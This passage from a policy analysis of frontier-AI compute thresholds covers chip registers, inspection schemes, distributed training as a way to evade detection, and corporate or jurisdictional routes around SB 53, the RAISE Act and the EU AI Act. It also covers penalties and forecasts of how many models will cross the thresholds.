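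A register of large clusters would cover developers that own their chips. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if their internal network was also fast enough. That is about 100,000 H100s in the 16-bit format. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster could complete a run at California's threshold in a month:

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days

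A cluster a quarter of that size could do the same run in four months, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. The order separately required developers to report the run, but the register was only a partial check on whether they did. A register can be a full check only if it includes every cluster large enough to complete a covered run in a reasonable time.

### Electricity, chip sales and people

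A cluster of 100,000 H100s can draw 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which a grid operator will notice. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But these methods work only for large sites. For example, training BLOOM, a language model with nearly twice GPT-3's training compute, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes. Regulators also can't tell from power use whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and the April review found no published study that measures how often monitoring power use would raise a false alarm.

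Chip sales are easier to follow at the source. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made the relevant class of advanced chips. A register could identify each chip and record every transfer until the chip is destroyed. According to the review, this is achievable in the near term.

Congress is considering a limited version for exports. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported AI chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says staff of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they could meet them. The staff put nothing in writing. Eastland's *US Congress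 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed.

In the signal method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because that is the farthest light can travel in half that time. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The method is precise enough to show that a chip has left the country where its buyer said it would be, but it would rarely identify a building. One estimate in the April review puts the cost of a network of several dozen servers below $1 million over several years.

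Inspections could do that if the owner doesn't know when to expect them, since an owner who knew the schedule could move the chips beforehand. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March committee text mentions only "periodic" audits and makes them one of several options.

Employees can reveal things that meters can't, including what the company intended. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report from May 2026, describes a model for rewarding them: a bill that would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines for illegal chip exports and forbid employers to retaliate. The bill doesn't cover training runs, and a similar reward for violations of SB 53 might be too small to matter. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so an informant would get at most $300,000, probably less than a year's pay for many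 of the engineers who would know about a hidden run.

Outside researchers can estimate a model's training compute after its release, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at the scale of GPT-4 by 2025. An estimate far above a threshold gives the regulator a reason to ask questions. But if the developer publishes neither the parameter count nor the token count, researchers have to rely partly on the model's performance, which is a less reliable indicator of compute now that developers get more capability from the same amount. Researchers have no basis for an estimate if the model never leaves the company.

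### Shavit's inspection scheme

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit set out the first full scheme for finding undeclared runs and checking declared ones. The title refers to DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The scheme has three parts:

1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and keeps a hash of them. A hash is a short code that acts as a fingerprint: it doesn't reveal the weights, but changing any weight would change the code.
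2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
3. Governments keep a directory of who owns the chips, so that inspectors know what exists.

Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the owner to explain the fingerprints of model weights stored on them. The developer must produce a transcript of the training run that led to exactly those weights. The inspectors repeat a few segments of the training to check that the transcript is genuine, and work out how much compute the whole run used. If the developer cannot explain a fingerprint, the inspectors have evidence of an undeclared run, even if it ended months ago.

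Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction f of all chips took part in an undeclared run and inspectors examine n chips, then:

chance of missing the run = (1 − f)^n

If 1% of all chips took part in an undeclared training run, inspecting 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% took part, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The number depends on the run's share of all chips, so for a run of a given size, it rises as the world's stock of chips grows.

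Transcripts contain trade secrets. In principle, a developer could protect them with a zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves a claim without revealing the data behind it, but Shavit considers this too slow for large models. He suggests instead that the developer and the inspectors repeat the training segments on a neutral cluster that both trust.

The scheme has two important gaps. Nobody has yet found an efficient method that provably stops a developer from inventing a false transcript. The inspectors also can't sample a chip that isn't in the directory, so smuggled chips would escape inspection. Spreading registered chips across many buildings wouldn't hide a run, though, because the inspectors pick chips from the directory.

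### How close the hardware is

Three years after Shavit's proposal, most of the parts that depend on the chip are still being researched. The April review classes proof-of-training methods and tamper-resistant meters as "requires R&D". Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants a false reading. The H100 can also prove some facts about the software it is running, but at the time of the review this worked for only one chip at a time, and a frontier run uses thousands.

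The review includes an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop proper meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough for regulators to rely on them. If the companies had started in April 2026, regulators could have begun relying on the meters sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Most chips already in data centres will never have them.

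The review recommends holding the meters to the standard that nuclear inspectors use for their seals, which is that tampering should leave evidence, even if it can't be prevented. A company might be able to open one chip and alter it, but doing this to thousands of chips without leaving a mark an inspector could find would be extremely expensive. A government could do more damage by secretly changing the design before the factory made the chips.

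### Training spread over many small sites

Most of these methods work by finding large, conspicuous data centres. A developer might avoid attention by training one model across many small sites connected by the internet. This would not lower the model's compute total under the EU and American laws, because operations count towards it wherever they take place.

Organisations have ordinary reasons to connect distant data centres. One site may not have enough electricity for a very large run, and universities or startups could pool their chips. A run split across sites is no harder to find if the sites are big or the owners declare it.

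In May 2026, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI, published the most detailed study of deliberate evasion, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The paper simulated a well-funded developer that had at most two years and had to spread its computing across many sites. Each site could have at most the computing speed of 16 H100s, and the sites communicated over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. The government was looking for the developer by monitoring electricity, heat, internet traffic and satellite images, and by inspecting suspicious buildings.

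The 16-chip limit comes from a 2025 proposal for an international treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and register every larger cluster. The limit makes sense if each site works alone. At 40% of peak speed for two years (740 days), 16 H100s would perform:

16 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (740 × 86,400) ≈ 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than half the treaty's limit. Rahman found that a developer could exceed every threshold in use if the sites worked together. The table gives the hardware cost, and its last column shows how much compute a well-designed run in a single data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

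| Compute target (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | Hardware cost | Equivalent single-site run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Proposed treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The targets already allow for the compute that the developer wastes because its sites exchange results slowly. At 10^25, spreading the work costs about three times as much as using one data centre. The last column makes a further deduction because a small site has little memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than it would like, on much more text than is efficient for that size. At 10^26, it uses 51 times the ideal amount of text.

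#### What the developer gets for its money

Rahman concludes that a developer could evade SB 53 with $3.8 billion of hardware, but the last column suggests that it would have little reason to. The resulting model would be about as good as one trained in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well below California's threshold. The developer could train the single-data-centre model openly without becoming a frontier developer, and renting the compute would cost about $15 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

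The same is true of the $31 million run at the EU threshold, because training an equally good model in one place would take only 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. To get a model it could not match with a run below the EU threshold, a developer would have to spend somewhere between $91 million, the cost of Rahman's next larger run, and $441 million. The finding is strongest for the proposed treaty, where $1.6 million is enough to train a better model than the limit would allow.

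Rahman considers the deduction for model size too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run. This objection is fair for a model trained on slightly too much text, but less convincing for one trained on 7 or 51 times the ideal amount.

#### Would anyone wait two years?

The time limit also favours the developer. If chips, methods and budgets are improving quickly, a company that starts later can overtake one that is still in the middle of a slow run. Rahman uses a formula from earlier work by Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

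T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here T is the time in years, and the three growth rates are for the computing power a dollar buys, the efficiency of training methods, and spending on AI. At the current rates Rahman cites, the result is about four and a half months. The two-year limit assumes that a treaty has greatly slowed all three.

California and the EU have no such treaty, so the two-year assumption doesn't suit their thresholds. A developer that had to finish in four and a half months would need more than five times as many chips, and the cost would rise by at least the same factor. Rahman says that developers could still exceed the thresholds in six months. That may be true, but it would cost them more than the table shows.

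#### How far the evidence goes

The largest real run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about one and a half times GPT-3's training compute, a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than half a percent of California's. Rahman based the simulation's main efficiency figures on experiments that trained at most 16 copies of a model at once, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. Covenant-72B did better than some of those figures predicted. But Rahman also makes assumptions that favor the developer, namely that it has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and that every site finishes its work on time.

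Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 very uncertain. The evidence for runs near 10^24 is much stronger, because they are only about twice the size of a run that has already happened.

#### The chance of getting caught

The study rates how well different measures would work against private groups and against governments, and how much they would burden everyone else. Rahman does not give a probability of detection.

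| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

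These are one researcher's judgments, and no government has tried to catch a run like this. But the argument that workers could expose a large distributed run is persuasive. A small team can operate one secure building, while a distributed run needs staff to buy, install and repair equipment at hundreds or thousands of sites, and any of those workers could reveal the run. Hardware purchases in the hundreds of millions of dollars also leave financial records, at least for private companies in market economies.

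### Ball's claim about thresholds

In an essay written soon after the veto of SB 1047, Ball argued that splitting training across facilities could defeat customer checks. If the law sets the amount of compute that triggers a check, anyone who wants to avoid one knows to stay below that amount at each facility. Ball expected the technique to improve because nearly everyone in AI has a use for it, including Chinese developers short of chips.

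Ball's essay is more cautious than the phrase "the fall of compute thresholds" in its title suggests. He thinks it unlikely that people will ever train leading models on millions of home computers, and says it is "not obvious" that even a less extreme version, in which many small sites train a large model together, will be possible. Rahman's simulation indicates that the less extreme version probably is possible, at least up to the scale of the EU threshold.

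Ball wants policymakers to assume that they cannot control AI development, and warns that trying would drive it underground, as with illegal drugs. Rahman, by contrast, thinks governments can find undeclared training runs if they combine a chip register, informants, inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

For the laws now in force, Ball's conclusion is too strong. A company would have to spend a lot of money and keep thousands of people quiet just to avoid publishing a framework and reporting incidents under SB 53. The comparison with drugs fits a ban better, because a developer would then have no legal way to get what it wants. His narrower objection to customer checks is sound, since a rule applied to each facility separately is easy to evade. The November export rule partly addresses this by adding linked sites together, although officials still have to discover the link.

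### What the remedies would cost

Cluster rules enacted or proposed to date have measured only computing speed, so a site can stay below the limit and still have enough memory to hold a large model. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. By his estimate, a developer would then need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model, and a run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly 50% more. The extra $15 million wouldn't stop a large company, but the additional sites would give investigators more employees, landlords and purchases to find.

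Rahman calls the burden on others low, since workstations and standard eight-chip servers would be exempt. That may be right for a form that asks only for the owner, the address and the number of chips. But a 16-chip limit would reach much further than any law so far. Ball says most universities have no more than a few hundred GPUs, shared among the whole faculty, and many of those clusters would have to register. If registration also let inspectors examine what the chips were doing, they would see unpublished research and perhaps medical data.

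Barnett suggests lowering the limit further if a memory rule isn't enough, but acknowledges that tracking would become harder and more intrusive. Each reduction would cover many more owners who have little to do with frontier AI. A legislature could limit the intrusion by collecting only ownership details from small clusters and requiring a court order before anyone examined what the clusters were used for.

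Barnett also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. This looks impractical, because providers would have to monitor a great many innocent customers for a very small chance of finding an undeclared training run. Most traffic is encrypted, so providers could judge it only by its volume and destination, and Rahman finds that a distributed run could fit within the bandwidth of an ordinary household connection.

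A chip register raises privacy concerns of its own. The April review cites warnings that a register could expose commercial secrets, and that an oppressive government could use it to decide who may have computing power. A register would also miss smuggled chips. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the bill on informants, says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. At Rahman's price of $25,000 for an H100, $100 million would buy 4,000 chips, though smugglers probably charge more. Running for a year at 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU threshold.

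Short-notice inspections would help find such chips. The United States and Russia used them between 2011 and 2022, inspecting each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year. But those inspectors had a list of sites. Inspectors looking for a distributed run would first need a tip about one location, then have to search the others at about the same time, because some training methods can continue after losing part of the network.

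Undeclared training runs are hardest to find when governments conduct them. Barnett points out that governments may have large numbers of AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let anyone inspect them. A rival state could not be sure what those chips were being used for, and a California or EU regulator would have no authority to ask.

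## Avoiding the rules through company structure, location and legal definitions

A company can also fall outside an AI law without hiding anything or changing how it trains its models. It might put its laboratory in a separate firm, decline to release a model in one market, or argue that a legal definition doesn't cover what it built. Whether this works depends mostly on how each law is worded.

### A rich laboratory with no revenue

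SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with a model above 10^26 FLOP and, counting affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors, sells nothing, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing would cost about $140 million. Money from investors isn't revenue, so the laboratory would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system.

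The table follows the text of the law in AGORA.

| SB 53 provision | Laboratory with no revenue | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Only if it deploys the model | Only if it deploys the model |
| Risk assessments and their results in that report | No | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
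| Ban on retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for those staff | No | Yes |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties | No | Yes |

The basic report contains little about danger. It gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. If the laboratory keeps the model to itself, it doesn't owe even that. (The National Law Review lists an internal channel for staff among the duties of all frontier developers, but the statute requires the anonymous one only from large developers.)

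The last row weakens the others. If the laboratory failed to report an incident, the state could not impose a penalty under SB 53. An employee could still sue over retaliation, and the Attorney General might try to use California's general law on unfair business practices.

The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is a reasonable test of size for an ordinary startup but a poor one for a company with billions in the bank. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made in response to opposition.

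The test also lags behind a company that grows quickly. A developer that earns $50 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028.

### Other ways to test for size

Anthropic's June framework (2026) combines a 10^25 FLOP threshold with a financial test, which a developer can meet through either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The financial test in New York's original RAISE Act was whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025).

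Four invented developers show how much the choice matters:

| Developer | SB 53's heavier duties | Anthropic's framework | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue, $600 million a year on research, model at 2 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
| No revenue, $1.5 billion a year on research, model at 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer with $50 billion in sales, almost none from AI, $300 million a year on AI research, model at 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
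| $600 million in AI revenue, model at 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic's framework does not cover the first developer, because it spends too little on research, or the third, because its revenue comes from shops. The RAISE Act's spending test covers both because it counts spending on the training itself, although a developer that owns its chips has to put a price on using them. A legislature could cover any developer that meets at least one of these tests.

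PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that an earlier Anthropic proposal set a revenue threshold of about $100 million and also counted capital spending of about $1 billion. The spending test would cover a laboratory that put most of its money into data centres, which the June version could miss.

The EU has no revenue test for these duties, so the laboratory with no revenue would have to meet all of them if it put its model on the European market.

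### Splitting a company

A company with large revenues might put its laboratory in one subsidiary and its sales in another. California, New York and Illinois deal with this by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's, where an affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer.

None of the three laws defines control. A parent that owns the whole laboratory clearly controls it, but it is less clear whether a cloud company does if it owns 30% of the laboratory, supplies all its chips and appoints one of its seven directors. American securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means. Copying that definition into the AI laws would let officials consider the chip contract too.

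A company could also spin off the laboratory by distributing the laboratory's shares to its own shareholders. If nobody controlled both companies afterwards, their revenues would no longer count together. But the parent would lose control of the laboratory, which is a large sacrifice to make to avoid some paperwork.

SB 53's affiliate clause pools revenue but does not mention compute. Suppose two sister companies train the same model in turn, each using 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", so neither company may be covered on its own. A court might decide that a parent directing both companies had used the full amount. The wording is clearer in New York and Illinois, where the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's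 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

Those two states also make large frontier developers file an ownership statement. A private company must list everyone who holds 5% or more, and former holders from the past five years. This would help officials trace affiliates, but a company that considers itself too small to be a large developer won't file. Requiring the statement from every frontier developer would fix that at little expense.

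### One company trains and another releases

SB 53 applies to whoever "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company remains a frontier developer even if it lets somebody else sell the model, and the seller does not become one. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that under New York's law, companies that only use, license, host or deploy other developers' models are not frontier developers.

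The company that trained the model would normally have to publish a transparency report when it gave the model to an independent seller, because "deploy" includes making a model available to a third party. It is less clear whether a sister company counts as a third party. The seller might also remove the safeguards described in the report, and the state laws would not require the seller to publish a new report.

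A revenue threshold can also miss a model that one company trains and another sells. If an independent seller earns $2 billion from a model and pays the trainer 20%, the trainer's revenue is $400 million. Neither company then has the heavier duties in California, and the affiliate clause doesn't apply because neither controls the other. A law could instead count all sales of the model, regardless of who sells it.

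It is less clear whether the laws cover someone who buys a whole model. New York and Illinois require a large developer to renew its ownership statement when a model changes owners. Both laws also let officials fine "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current statement, but neither defines "large frontier model". Officials could argue that this provision covers the buyer, who could reply that only large frontier developers have to file.

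The EU handles commissioned training better. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that pays a contractor to train its model therefore can't pass the duties to the contractor.

### Training abroad and leaving a market

Moving the training run abroad does little to help a company avoid the AI Act, because the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

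The American state laws are less uniform. New York's covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a model could be covered because a team in Manhattan worked on it, even if the chips were in Texas. Illinois's law uses similar words, but only for its ownership statement. California's SB 53 has no clause on territory.

A legal note on Mondaq concludes that all three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. SB 53 does not contain that wording, but the reading is sensible for a company with Californian customers, because states can generally regulate what companies sell within their borders. In 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that also affected farms elsewhere.

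Even under this reading, a laboratory in Texas could escape the state laws if it had no staff or customers in the three states and used its model only internally. New York's law wouldn't cover it. SB 53's definitions might, but California would struggle to show that the laboratory had a connection with the state. A federal law could close this gap because it wouldn't require a connection with any particular state.

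Leaving the three states would cost most commercial developers far more than complying. The states contain more than a fifth of the US population, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) expects advanced developers to operate there anyway, which would make the state rules a national standard in practice.

Withholding a model is a better way to avoid the EU's rules, because the main duties depend on placing the model on the market. Meta's September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, but reports at the time pointed to data-protection law more than to the AI Act. The case therefore shows that a large company will withhold a model from the EU, but doesn't establish that one would do so to avoid a compute threshold.

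The licence still let Europeans use finished products that contained the models. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. That company then owes the provider's duties, but it may know little about how the model was trained.

### Arguing over what the model is

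All three state laws apply only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A developer could argue that a model trained only on genetic sequences doesn't meet this definition, however much compute it used. The argument would be weaker for a coding model, since software has so many uses. A legislature could drop the generality requirement for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, because few harmless single-purpose tools will ever need that much compute.

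Developers also have some freedom to decide when an updated model needs a new report. The duty applies to a "substantially modified" version, and the laws leave large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

Some laws exempt certain institutions and contracts. New York exempts colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a developer working for the military could have fewer duties than one doing the same work for a bank.

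### French firms with 49 employees

The best evidence on how companies respond to legal size limits comes from France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees. A firm that reaches this size must, for example, set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for collective layoffs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effects in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

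"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" found that the number of French firms drops sharply at 50 employees, where many labour laws start to apply, and that unusually many firms have just under 50. In the paper's economic model, a firm that would otherwise have grown slightly past the limit does better by staying at 49, while a much more productive firm accepts the rules and keeps growing. The paper estimates that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4% of GDP in the main case, but only 0.9% if wages could fall freely.

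Some of those firms may have had more than 49 employees. In a 2022 policy brief, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared the headcounts firms reported with those the authorities calculated from payroll records. The clustering was much weaker in the official counts, which suggests that many firms had under-reported their staff instead of limiting their hiring.

AI developers could respond in either way, because they count their own training compute. A developer that stays slightly below a compute threshold also gives up less than a firm that turns away workers, because its model loses almost no capability. If the duties were expensive, it would be unsurprising for models to cluster just below the threshold.

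Researchers could look for avoidance by comparing the number of models in two bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and 1.0 to 1.25 × 10^26. Without avoidance, the numbers should be roughly equal. If ten models fell in the two bands, chance alone would put at least nine in the lower band about 1% of the time. Researchers would also have to check that the pattern appeared only after the law, and not at other round numbers, since developers may just prefer round amounts of compute.

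No well-known study finds such clustering among AI models, and current data could hardly support one. Mondaq's note puts only a handful of models above 10^26, though it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Outside estimates are also too imprecise, since even the two accepted counting methods differ on average by more than the width of either band. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26 doesn't show clustering either, because he didn't say how far below.

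### Penalties and enforcement

A company will go to the trouble of avoiding a law only if breaking it would cost more. The maximum penalties differ enormously:

| Law or proposal | Maximum penalty | Who can face it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |
| RAISE Act and Illinois law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers |
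| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any provider of a general-purpose model |
| Anthropic's framework | No figure, but rising with repeated violations and global revenue | Covered developers |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. The EU's maximum cannot fall below a fixed amount, so the laboratory with no revenue could still be fined. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

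An early version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final version, penalties for separate violations can still add up. If a court counted four missed summaries of internal risk separately, the maximum would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. Failing to file New York's ownership statement costs another $1,000 a day.

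These sums are small compared with the cost of reorganising a company or leaving a market. If a developer would save $5 million a year by ignoring SB 53 and expected a single $1 million fine, openly breaking the law would be cheaper than almost any scheme to avoid it. Developers have other reasons to comply, including their reputation and the risk that employees will report them, and many published safety frameworks before the law required it. But even if companies don't restructure to avoid SB 53, they might do so under a law with expensive duties and heavy fines. A legislature that raises the penalties should therefore also tighten the definitions.

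Regulators have had little time for enforcement. SB 53 is less than a year old, and the Commission has been able to fine providers only since August. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later. In California's view, SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, so the state had no reporting failure to punish.

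Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one of reports from employees. Both summaries will be anonymized, so the public may not learn which companies they concern unless the Attorney General sues.

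## Revising the number as training becomes cheaper

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as AI companies spend more on training and improve their methods. Higher spending pushes more models over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

Cheaper chips, like bigger budgets, let more companies afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, but they don't change what such a model can do. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds in light of both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the thresholds, but more efficient hardware is, if anything, a reason to raise them.

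### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability vary widely. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The low end comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues estimated about 6 times a year, with wide uncertainty, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The same month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated 16 to 60 for developers catching up with a capability others had already reached. Pistillo and colleagues cite an older estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year.

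If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time in years until a capability needs only a tenth of the compute is:

t = log 10 ÷ log g

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Improvement per year (g) | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
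| 16 | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The last row is hard to believe as a two-year forecast. It would mean matching one of today's very large models with less than a tenth of GPT-3's training compute. A rate of 60 may be possible for a few months after a breakthrough, when other developers copy what worked, but it probably can't last.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the estimated rate depends on which models are compared. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Dario Amodei thought it came close to American models seven to ten months older. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus both fit that description, and Epoch AI estimates that their training took 3.8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used about a twelfth of GPT-4o's compute seven months later, which implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 50 a year. The factor is only about 7 if the comparison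 is with Claude 3 Opus, which was nearly ten months older and used about five times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. Neither rate is reliable, because Epoch AI inferred both American totals from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The catch-up rate is more relevant to a threshold. A legislature mainly wants to know how soon models below the threshold will have a capability that already worries it, and developers who reach that capability later will have the first developer's example to follow.

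Barnett points out that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, eventually no threshold will work, because somebody could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip. One H100, which is much more powerful than a consumer chip, performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year at 40% of its peak speed. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today could be trained on one H100 in a year after about eight years of such progress, or after about five years if it fell by a factor of 6. That is a long way to extrapolate, and there may be a limit to how much capability so little compute can produce.

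### How many models will cross the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning) contains the most detailed forecast. Kumar and Manning start from the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and assign 30% to 40% of it to training models for release. They then divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median, with the 90% range in brackets. The first two columns of forecasts are running totals, while the last counts only each year's new models.

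| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on data from 2020 to 2023, and its ranges included every count from those years. They had also used those years to fit the model, so this is weaker support than a successful test on other years would be.

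Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, which starts from investment in the largest run. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for AI investment give 10 and 80 for the earlier date. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they could share errors. A forecast by Erben and colleagues ranges from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, which is too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing around.

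The early counts fit the forecasts. In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Epoch AI's list, whose newest models date from mid-2025, has 33 above 10^25 and another 22 that might be, so the year-end forecast of 45 was reasonable. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is more speculative.

The forecast for 10^26 now looks less secure. Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that level, which suggests that at least one leading company has scaled up more slowly than the trend. If the "handful" of models above 10^26 in Mondaq's legal note is a current figure, it is well below 12, the low end of the forecast range for the end of 2026.

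These counts also differ from the number of models a regulator would have to look at. They cover only released models, not those that companies keep for internal use, and Epoch AI counts a base model and its later reasoning versions as one. On the other hand, they include some models that are available only in China or came out before the EU's duties began.

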